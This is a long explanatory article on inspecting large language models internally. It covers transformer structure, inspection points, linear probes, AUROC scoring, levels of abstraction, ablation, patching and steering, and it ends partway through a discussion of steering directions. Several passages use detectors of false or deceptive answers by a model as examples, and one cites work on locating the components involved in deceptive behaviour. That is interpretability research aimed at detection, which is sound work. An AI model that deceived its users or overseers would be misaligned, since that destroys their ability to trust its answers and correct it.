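# Inspecting large language models at several internal points: levels of abstraction, choice of inspection points and justified trust

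## What happens inside a language model and where it can be inspected

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To produce an answer, a program picks one of the likely pieces, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Training, rather than programmers, produced the rules these layers follow, by adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the predictions became good. The weights are not labelled with what they do.

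Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can still save, study or change any number it computes while it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to find out how a model arrives at an answer, which often isn't clear from the answer itself.

### One prompt, from text to prediction

Almost all current language models share a design called the transformer. One prompt from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, is enough to show its parts: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is "8". Producing it takes two facts, that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, although the word "spider" is not in the prompt.

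The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, and rare words are split into several. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives 200,064. The spider prompt has eleven words, so it is about eleven tokens long.

Next, the model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. All embeddings in a model have the same length, called the model's width. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the width is 8,192, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At this stage, the embedding for "webs" is the same whether the text is about animals or the internet.

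Each token's list then passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. If h is the list and F is whatever a layer computes from it, then after layer ℓ

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁).

The list built up in this way is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for layers to affect one another. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

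A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, and they are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. "Attention" is a technical name for a weighted average. For a given position, a head computes a weight aⱼ for that position and for every earlier position j, by comparing the vectors at the two places; the weights are positive and add up to 1. Its output is

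Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼ M),

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and M is a matrix of weights that belongs to the head. The weights a settle where the information comes from, and M settles which information moves and in what form it arrives. In the spider prompt, a head could give a large weight to "webs" when it computes its output for "is", and so carry something about webs to the end of the sentence. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in every layer, all running side by side, and the layer adds all their outputs to the stream.

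Attention heads never attend to later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls the last position the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the model's width. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function. Each neuron has a set of input weights, which determine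 what it responds to, and a fixed vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds. For example, a neuron might respond to web-spinning and add something related to spiders, though real neurons seldom have such clear roles. Llama 3 70B has 28,672 neurons per layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only "8", "6" and "4", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

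Claude Sonnet 4.5 does put "8" first. The *Global Workspace* study found the word "spider" in the residual stream at the model's middle layers, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the output. Replacing it there with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Findings like this make internal inspection attractive because they reveal steps that no reader of the output could see.

### Activations, directions and features

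An activation is the vector that some part of the model computes while it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one text to the next. The residual stream at "webs" after layer 40 is an activation, and so is the output of one attention head at one position.

Reading an activation in the residual stream number by number is of little use, because there is no reason to expect any single number to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before, with different numbers in every slot. Neurons are better suited to being read individually, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

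A direction survives a rotation. For a vector u of length 1, the dot product h · u (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far the activation h extends along u. In this kind of research, a feature is a direction that stands for one concept, so a large h · u means the concept is present. The classic example is older than the transformer and comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the result to the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" acts as a direction for "capital of".

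The idea that concepts in general take this form is a hypothesis (the linear representation hypothesis). Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. The term usually means a property of the input that a human can interpret, but a model may well track properties that nobody has a word for.

Language models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. A model can do this by giving features directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which is called superposition. Superposition leads to some interference between features and to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats such neurons as a main obstacle to reverse-engineering these networks.

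### Counting the places to look

An inspection point is a place where someone reads or alters an activation. It is identified by a layer, a token position and a component, for example "the residual stream, after layer 40, at the token 'webs'". Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two, has 80,000 inspection points in the residual stream if we count one after each layer at each token.

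| What one reads | Per layer and token | 80 layers, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (a vector) | 1 | 80,000 |
| Attention head output (a vector) | 64 | 5,120,000 |
| Neuron (a single number) | 28,672 | 2,293,760,000 |

Even the 80,000 vectors in the first row hold about 655 million numbers. That row counts the residual stream only once per layer, although it can also be read between the attention heads and the MLP. Newer models make the totals larger. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from 2026, has 93 layers, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that accept a million tokens at once. At that length, a model with 80 layers would produce 80 million residual-stream vectors for one text.

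Some recent designs also upset the picture of one stream per token. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel streams, stacked in a matrix X. Each layer mixes them into a single input, computes as usual, and spreads its output back over all of them:

X′ = BX + C F(AX),

where the model computes the mixing matrices A, B and C partly from the text itself. "The residual stream after layer 40" is then ambiguous, since it could mean one of the streams, the whole stack, or the blend that the next layer receives. Kimi K3 departs from the running sum in another way: its layers weight and combine stored summaries of earlier blocks of layers, at most nine vectors in all. *Depth Memory* (2026) treats multi-stream designs as a kind of memory, with a rule for writing and a rule for reading.

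Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. They trained a model with four streams and 781 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and tested what each stream contributes. When they erased streams 1 and 3 together, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the effect on the output, averaged over layers, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, even though the contents of the two looked much alike. Someone who had read only stream 1 would have had a poor idea of what the model was relying on. Whether large models divide the work between streams in the same way is an open question.

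In practice, people inspect only a sample of these vectors. A computer can save all of them for one short text, but a person cannot interpret them all, and a company that serves millions of conversations would not want to store them. The *Global Workspace* study reports its results at 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100 to show depth as a percentage. Many studies narrow the sample further, to a single token position. These choices are reasonable, but each risks missing something important elsewhere in the model.

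### The linear probe

Suppose someone has picked an inspection point and wants to know whether the activation there carries a certain piece of information, such as whether the text concerns a spider. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for networks that classify images. They run the network on many labelled examples, save the activation h for each, and train a small separate classifier to predict the label from h:

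softmax(Wh + b).

W is a matrix with one row per possible label, and b is a list of offsets. Training the probe changes only W and b, not the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many spots at once.

With two labels the formula reduces to a single score, s = w · h + b, and a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 8,192. Two texts about spiders give (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and two texts about ants give (1, −2) and (−2, 1). No cut-off on either number alone separates the spider texts from the ant texts, but the sum of the two numbers does, since it is 2 for both spider texts and −1 for both ant texts. A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −0.5 therefore gives the spider texts a score of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82, and the ant texts a score of −1.5, or 0.18. A new text at (0, 1) would get a probability of 0.62. The points where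 the score is 0 form a line between the two groups, and w is perpendicular to it. This w is the probe's direction, and researchers often take it as their estimate of the feature.

In 8,192 dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane. With so many weights, a probe can separate a few hundred examples even if their labels are random, so only its performance on examples it did not see in training matters.

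A linear probe's accuracy depends on the form the information takes, not only on how much of it is present. Alain and Bengio note that each layer of an image network can only preserve or lose information about the input. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% near the output, because the later layers had put the information into a form that a linear boundary could separate. In a language model, the information at a single position can also grow, because attention heads bring in material from other tokens. A linear probe may still fail when the information is present in a more tangled form, and even a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found.

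### Scoring a detector

Studies of probes usually report their success as an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a falsehood detector might score three false answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one false and one true answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

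Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it can be calculated without choosing an alarm threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead anyone who has to use one. Suppose 10 in 10,000 answers are false. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 might catch nine of them at a threshold that also flags 5% of the true answers. It would then raise about 500 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be wrong. If half of all answers were false, the AUROC would be the same, but about 95% of the alarms at that threshold would be right.

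A researcher might sample a few layers of a model, train a probe on one of them to detect false answers, and obtain an AUROC of 0.95. They may also have found a neuron that responds to the same cases and have a rough account of the steps by which the model reaches its answer. These findings may describe one thing at several levels, or different things that happen to coincide. The researcher may also have looked in the wrong places, since they read only a few hundred vectors out of millions. Even if both questions had good answers, someone reading the model's answer would still need to know how far these findings justify believing it.

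## Three meanings of "level of abstraction"

"Level of abstraction" can mean depth, grain or level of explanation. Depth is how far through the stack of layers one looks, for example with a probe at layer 40. Grain is the size of the unit one describes, such as a single neuron that responds to the same texts as the probe. The unit can also be a feature, a circuit (a group of components that work together on a task) or a whole activation. Level of explanation is the kind of question one answers, for example how the model reached its answer step by step.

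Grain, level of explanation and depth are separate scales, but the literature often conflates them, partly because the phrase "level of abstraction" fits all three. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use the phrase for grain, meaning whether a network is described by its neurons, its circuits or its larger modules. In a footnote they call this choice orthogonal to the level of explanation, so knowing where a finding falls on one scale doesn't tell you where it falls on the other.

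### Marr's levels of explanation

The levels of explanation come from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. He argued in 1982 that one can almost never understand a complex system by adding up the properties of its parts. For example, physicists describe a gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without an equation for every particle, although the two descriptions must be consistent. Marr proposed three levels for systems that process information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes to solve it. The implementation level covers what physical parts carry out those steps.

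He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it could work in decimal or binary. To add 27 and 15 in decimal, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, giving 42. In binary, the same sum is 11011 + 01111 = 101010 and takes five carries instead of one. At the implementation level, either procedure could run on gears or on silicon.

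The prompt about the animal that spins webs allows the same treatment.

| Level | Adding 27 and 15 | "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Give the sum of two numbers | Give the number of legs of the animal described |
| Algorithmic | Add the units, carry, add the tens | Identify the animal, then recall how many legs it has |
| Implementation | Gears or transistors | The layers, token positions, heads and neurons that carry out the two steps |

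The left column is documented, because an engineer designed the cash register. The algorithmic entry in the right column is a hypothesis. The model could instead have learned a direct link from "webs" and "legs" to "8", without the intermediate step of "spider", and its output would be the same. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6". This supports the two-step account, because a direct link gives no reason to expect that change.

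Even the computational entry is open to dispute, since a language model is trained to predict text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from this objective, which suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this should make no difference. They cite supporting tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, it scored 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. These scores come from an older model, but they show that "it counts letters" was too generous a description of what GPT-4 did.

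A level of explanation is also different from an amount of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a method for training neural networks by many small adjustments to the weights. Adam is a specific version with its own schedule of adjustments, and Adam with a fixed learning rate is more specific still. Each description is more detailed than the one before, but all three describe an algorithm.

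The number of levels need not be three. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had listed four in 1976, with one between the algorithm and the hardware for the basic mechanisms that the algorithm relies on. Later work dropped this level, but Vilas and colleagues bring it back and call its contents primitives, the building blocks from which a system assembles its algorithms. For the recall of facts, they suggest a memory made of paired vectors, in which a "key" detects a pattern and a "value" supplies the associated information. An MLP neuron can serve as such a pair, with its input weights as the key and the fixed vector it adds to the stream as the value.

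### Floridi's observables

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Floridi (2008) defines a level of abstraction more exactly, as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable together with a statement of its possible values and the feature of the system it represents. A wine taster's level includes sweetness, acidity and colour, while a buyer's includes the maker, the vintage and the price. The two levels suit different purposes, and neither is higher than the other.

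Some levels are ordered. Floridi describes a traffic light with one observable, colour, which takes the values red, amber and green. These three values are enough in Rome but not in Oxford, where red and amber also light up together. Someone who builds traffic lights might record the wavelength instead. The wavelength determines the colour but not the reverse, so the two levels are nested.

A linear probe creates nested levels too. At the most detailed level, one records the whole activation after layer 40. One can then calculate the probe's score from the activation and a verdict from the score, "spider" if the score is above 0 and "no spider" otherwise. Each step discards information. Someone who keeps only the verdicts cannot tell a score of 0.1 from a score of 10, and nobody can recover the activation from the score. The choice of observables therefore determines which questions one can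 answer from the data.

Floridi also requires that related levels be consistent. The behaviour of a system at a level is the set of combinations of values that can occur there. A combination that is impossible at the abstract level must also be impossible when translated to the detailed level. If the four lights at a crossing are never all green, their four wavelengths must never all lie in the green band. Likewise, if a probe's verdict is "spider" for every text about spiders, the activations for those texts must all lie on the "spider" side of the probe's hyperplane, and a single activation on the other side refutes the claim about verdicts.

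In another of Floridi's examples, an observer watches a chess game but can see only which column each piece is in. A bishop's move looks just like a rook's move along a row, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the rows is equally puzzled. Combining the two records move by move gives the whole game, which shows that the apparent randomness came from a missing observable. Similarly, when someone reads only part of a language model, a component might seem to respond erratically because an observable is missing.

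Floridi's definition is a way of stating one's position on the scales of depth, grain and level of explanation, rather than a fourth scale. For example, "the residual stream after layer 40 at the last token" fixes a depth and a grain, and limits which explanations one can test. Floridi complains that Marr's scheme leaves this choice implicit, so a level can look as if the system itself determined it. Stating the observables first makes the choice explicit. One can still compare levels by how well they use the data and how well they predict, so not every choice is equally good.

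### Where the three meanings come apart

The contents of a language model's layers can't become steadily more abstract all the way from the first layer to the last, because the next-token scores come straight from the last layer's output. At the final position, that output must hold something as concrete as "8", whereas the unspoken "spider" appeared in the middle layers. One has to measure how the contents of a real model change with depth.

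Small units needn't have simple meanings either. By the time the residual stream reaches an MLP neuron, attention may already have added information from the whole text so far. If a direction in the stream represents "this text is ironic", a neuron whose input weights point in that direction will respond to irony, a complex property, even though the neuron's activation is a single number. Conversely, the embedding of "webs" at the start of the model is a vector of thousands of numbers that only identifies the token.

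*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the part of the model that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. In these terms, grain is a property of the vehicle and abstractness is a property of the content. Researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle and the content, which makes it easy to assume that a small vehicle must have simple content.

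A neuron can represent something abstract without being the right unit to study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. They cite studies of image networks that found single units that detected whole objects, and in some cases researchers changed the network's behaviour by manipulating these units. But they also cite work in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that individually responded to the task. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest testing a proposed unit against larger and smaller ones. If a neuron seems to detect spiders, researchers would check whether the other neurons together carry the same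 information. If a large population seems to detect them, researchers would check whether a small circuit is enough.

A finer-grained description is also not necessarily a deeper explanation. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a neuron or circuit that affects the output without identifying what operation it performs. "Neuron 7,000 in layer 40 matters for the answer" gives a precise location but doesn't explain how the model gets from webs to eight legs.

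### How a finding at one level limits another

He et al., Vilas et al. and Ku et al. all want researchers to study language models at several of Marr's levels, partly because work at each level answers questions that work at the others leaves open. He et al. and Vilas et al. also develop the stronger argument that findings at one level limit what can be true at another.

The tests of GPT-4 are a top-down example of this. A procedure that counts letters one by one and reports the total should be about as accurate for 29 letters as for 30. GPT-4's accuracy differed by 80 percentage points between the two, so behavioural evidence alone shows that it was not simply following this procedure.

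The hardware or architecture also limits which higher-level descriptions of a model can be correct. Suppose a model with 80 layers has to add 1 to a number made of 200 nines, and each layer can settle at most one carry. Models write numbers from left to right, so the model must work out whether a carry reaches the left-hand end before it writes the first digit. Carrying one digit at a time would take 200 steps, but the model has only 80. If it still gets the first digit right without writing out any working, it must be using another method, such as checking all the digits at once for an unbroken run of nines. Vilas and colleagues make the general point that some whole tasks are beyond what a given architecture can compute, so no correct description of the model can include solving them.

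These limits are lopsided. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a 2026 paper on assessing consciousness in AI, writes Marr's levels as two maps,

g: implementation states → algorithmic states,
h: algorithmic states → computational states,

and both are many-to-one. Once g and h are fixed, two systems in the same implementation state must also be in the same algorithmic and computational states. The reverse fails, because many implementations can share an algorithm and many algorithms can compute the same function. Knowledge from above therefore narrows the options below without settling them. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Commentators discussed in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) raise the same problem for comparisons with people: even if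 a model matched human behaviour perfectly, this alone wouldn't show that it processes sentences the way people do.

Skipping a level can lead to wrong predictions. Vilas and colleagues recall that researchers had traced the storage of facts in a GPT model to its middle MLP layers, which made those layers the obvious place to edit a fact. Later work found that the location was not a reliable guide to successful editing. Vilas and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that researchers had misidentified the layers' role because nobody had spelled out the algorithm step by step.

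He and colleagues find the computational level the most neglected, and use deception as their example. In the work they reviewed, researchers often looked for the parts of a model involved in deceptive behaviour, but far less often asked what should count as a lie by a language model. If the training examples for the probe that detects false answers mix lies with honest mistakes, the probe may have learned to detect uncertainty. More detail about the model's neurons won't reveal this to a researcher who hasn't defined what counts as a lie.

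### The "leaky abstraction" objection

All of this assumes that we can tell Marr's levels apart in a language model. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds the scheme useful but calls it a leaky abstraction, a programming term for a simplification that fails to hide the details it was supposed to hide. Angelou argues that the boundary between levels tends to be a choice, and that whoever makes that choice should justify it.

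Vilas and colleagues are more confident. They say in an appendix that computer science formally separates a problem from the algorithms that solve it, and that one can recognise the implementation level by terms such as "MLP layers" and "attention heads". They think only algorithms and primitives are hard to tell apart.

The way people use the levels favours Angelou. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, alongside neurons. Davies and Khakzar's *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats the study of circuits as the study of algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which cites Angelou, reserves the implementation level for matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, and concludes that we already know essentially everything about that level. The border can move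 even within one paper. Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) puts a network's architecture at the implementation level when discussing a system that learns to play video games, but at the algorithmic level when discussing the image-processing part of that system on its own.

Vocabulary doesn't settle such cases, because one sentence can mix terms from both levels. For example, "This head copies the animal's name to the last position" takes "head" from the implementation and "copies" from the algorithm. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the distinction between the two levels.

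The boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels is also blurred. Researchers use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, to predict human language processing. Surprisal seems to belong to the computational level because its definition doesn't specify how to compute the probability. However, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that researchers who take surprisal values from whichever language model best fits human data have thereby selected a particular algorithmic implementation.

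Angelou takes a pragmatist position and proposes keeping the three levels as a flexible tool for organising explanations, with the borders drawn where they help the research. This seems right for sorting studies, since classifying a circuit as algorithm or implementation makes no difference to the experiment that found it. Hamrick and Mohamed even welcome disagreements about classification, because they expose hidden assumptions.

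Findings at different levels can still limit one another even if the borders between levels are movable. Suppose that replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model had left the answer at "8". This would have counted against the two-step account whichever level one assigned the experiment to. The conflict depends on the claim that the replaced part of the activation stands for the animal, which links the two descriptions. The map g expresses this link, and causal abstraction is a way of testing it. A researcher could avoid the conflict by changing the link, deciding after the experiment failed that some other part of the activation had stood for the animal all along. Angelou is therefore right that a choice needs defending, but the most important choice is how to link the levels.

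If the borders between levels can be moved, it is also easy to count evidence twice. Someone who finds a circuit can report it once as an algorithm and again as an implementation, and then claim that two levels agree, though there was only one experiment. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, anyone who has a model's weights already knows its implementation, so "confirmed at the implementation level" would add almost nothing. The rule "Draw the borders where they help" doesn't exclude double counting, because what helps depends on the aim, and a longer list of levels can help someone who wants to impress a customer.

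Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, but they apply a stricter standard, judging each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. With that standard added, the pragmatist proposal is defensible. Researchers can draw the borders between Marr's levels wherever they like, provided they state their observables and the link between levels before the experiment, and count independent tests instead of levels.

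## Information that is present and information that is used

A property is decodable at an inspection point if a probe can predict it from the activations there, on examples the probe wasn't trained on. The model relies on the property at that point if removing or changing that information changes the model's output. A probe that detects false answers with an AUROC of 0.95 shows that falsity is decodable, but not that the model relies on it.

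Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to illustrate how information can be present without being used. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating with it uses only the information about streets.

A probe can even produce information that the model never computed. Suppose a model reads two digits and stores each in its own slot, so that 3 and 4 give the activation (3, 4). A linear probe with weights (1, 1) returns 7, although the model never added the digits. A probe with a hidden layer can also learn to tell whether the sum is odd, which a linear probe can't do. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out a real case, the depth of bracket nesting in a text. This depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a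 linear probe can read it from any activation that merely keeps the two counts.

### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict these labels. A probe can get random labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

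| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe memorised arbitrary labels almost as well as it learned grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Penalising large weights also helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not. Which layer looked better depended on the measure. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

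However, selectivity is an imperfect measure of the probe's strength. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially, so the score also depends on the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy.

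Recent work uses a control designed to rule out a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success or failure from activations at different positions. Such a probe could use the activation only to identify the position, then predict that position's usual success rate. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

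These controls don't test whether the model relies on the information. The probe that adds 3 and 4 would pass them easily, since its two weights can't memorise random labels. Testing reliance requires changing the activation and observing the effect.

### Ablation

An ablation removes something from an activation and lets the model carry on. To remove a direction u of length 1, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

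h′ = h − (h · u)u.

If a model fails at a task after researchers try to remove some information from it, the model seems to have needed that information. If its performance doesn't change, it seems not to have needed it. Both inferences assume that the information is really gone.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information more thoroughly. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They did this to the activations from which BERT, a Google model from 2018, predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

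| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row is the most important because a probe could identify the start of a phrase far more often than the 59% achieved by guessing, yet deleting this information did not hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers, so the result concerns only this inspection point. The huge drop in the grammatical dependency row is much weaker evidence of use than it seems, because deleting a random 738 of the 768 dimensions at this point was nearly as destructive. Across the six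 properties they tested, which is a small number, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion.

Many studies delete only the direction their probe found. Jiang shows why this fails, using an example activation that stores a property y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first slot, the ablation gives (0, y), and a newly trained probe can still read y from the second. The model's accuracy then collapses if later layers read the first slot, even though y is still there, and doesn't change if they read the second, even though the model depends on y.

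In Jiang's experiments on small models, a new probe trained after one direction was deleted came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Repeated deletion showed that the models relied on representations that had looked irrelevant for most of their task performance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Retraining the probe after an ablation is an easy way to check whether the information remains, although it can't rule out that the information survives in a non-linear form.

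### Patching

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (A) and "The Colosseum is in" (B). One runs the model on A and saves the activation at a chosen point, then runs it on B and overwrites the activation at the same point with the saved one:

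h_B′ = h_A.

If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation carries enough information to determine the city. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, one replaces just that component:

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

The replacement of "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a similar swap, along directions from a tool called the J-lens.

Causal tracing is a variant for locating facts. One adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer produces "Seattle", and then restores the original activation at one point. The effect of that point is

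p(Seattle | noisy subject, h restored) − p(Seattle | noisy subject).

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001 with the noise, so a point that restored most of the lost probability would seem to hold the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such points are the right places to change a fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly. They edited these facts with ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The results were nearly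 the same for edits that erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them.

Their tentative explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but they consider where to intervene a different question.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that don't have to write from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across layers (a correlation of 0.98), but in another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. Tracing results can also change with the wording of a sentence. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the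 wording.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αu.

If the output changes as expected, the later layers respond to the direction u. Researchers often set u to the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. They also often reuse a direction found by a probe, assuming that the direction that best detects a property is also best for changing it.

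Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A small example shows how it could fail. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, y + n and n, where y is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, and n is noise that varies from text to text. On average, only the first number differs between true and false answers, so the mean difference is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. But steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which contains only noise.

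Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is a matrix describing how activations vary among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far to ignore that variation. If the noise in the example has variance τ, then w is proportional to (τ + λ, −τ). This is (1, −1) at λ = 0 and (2, −1) at λ = τ, and it approaches (1, 0) as λ grows. In a real model, τ stands for the average variance per dimension among texts with the same label.

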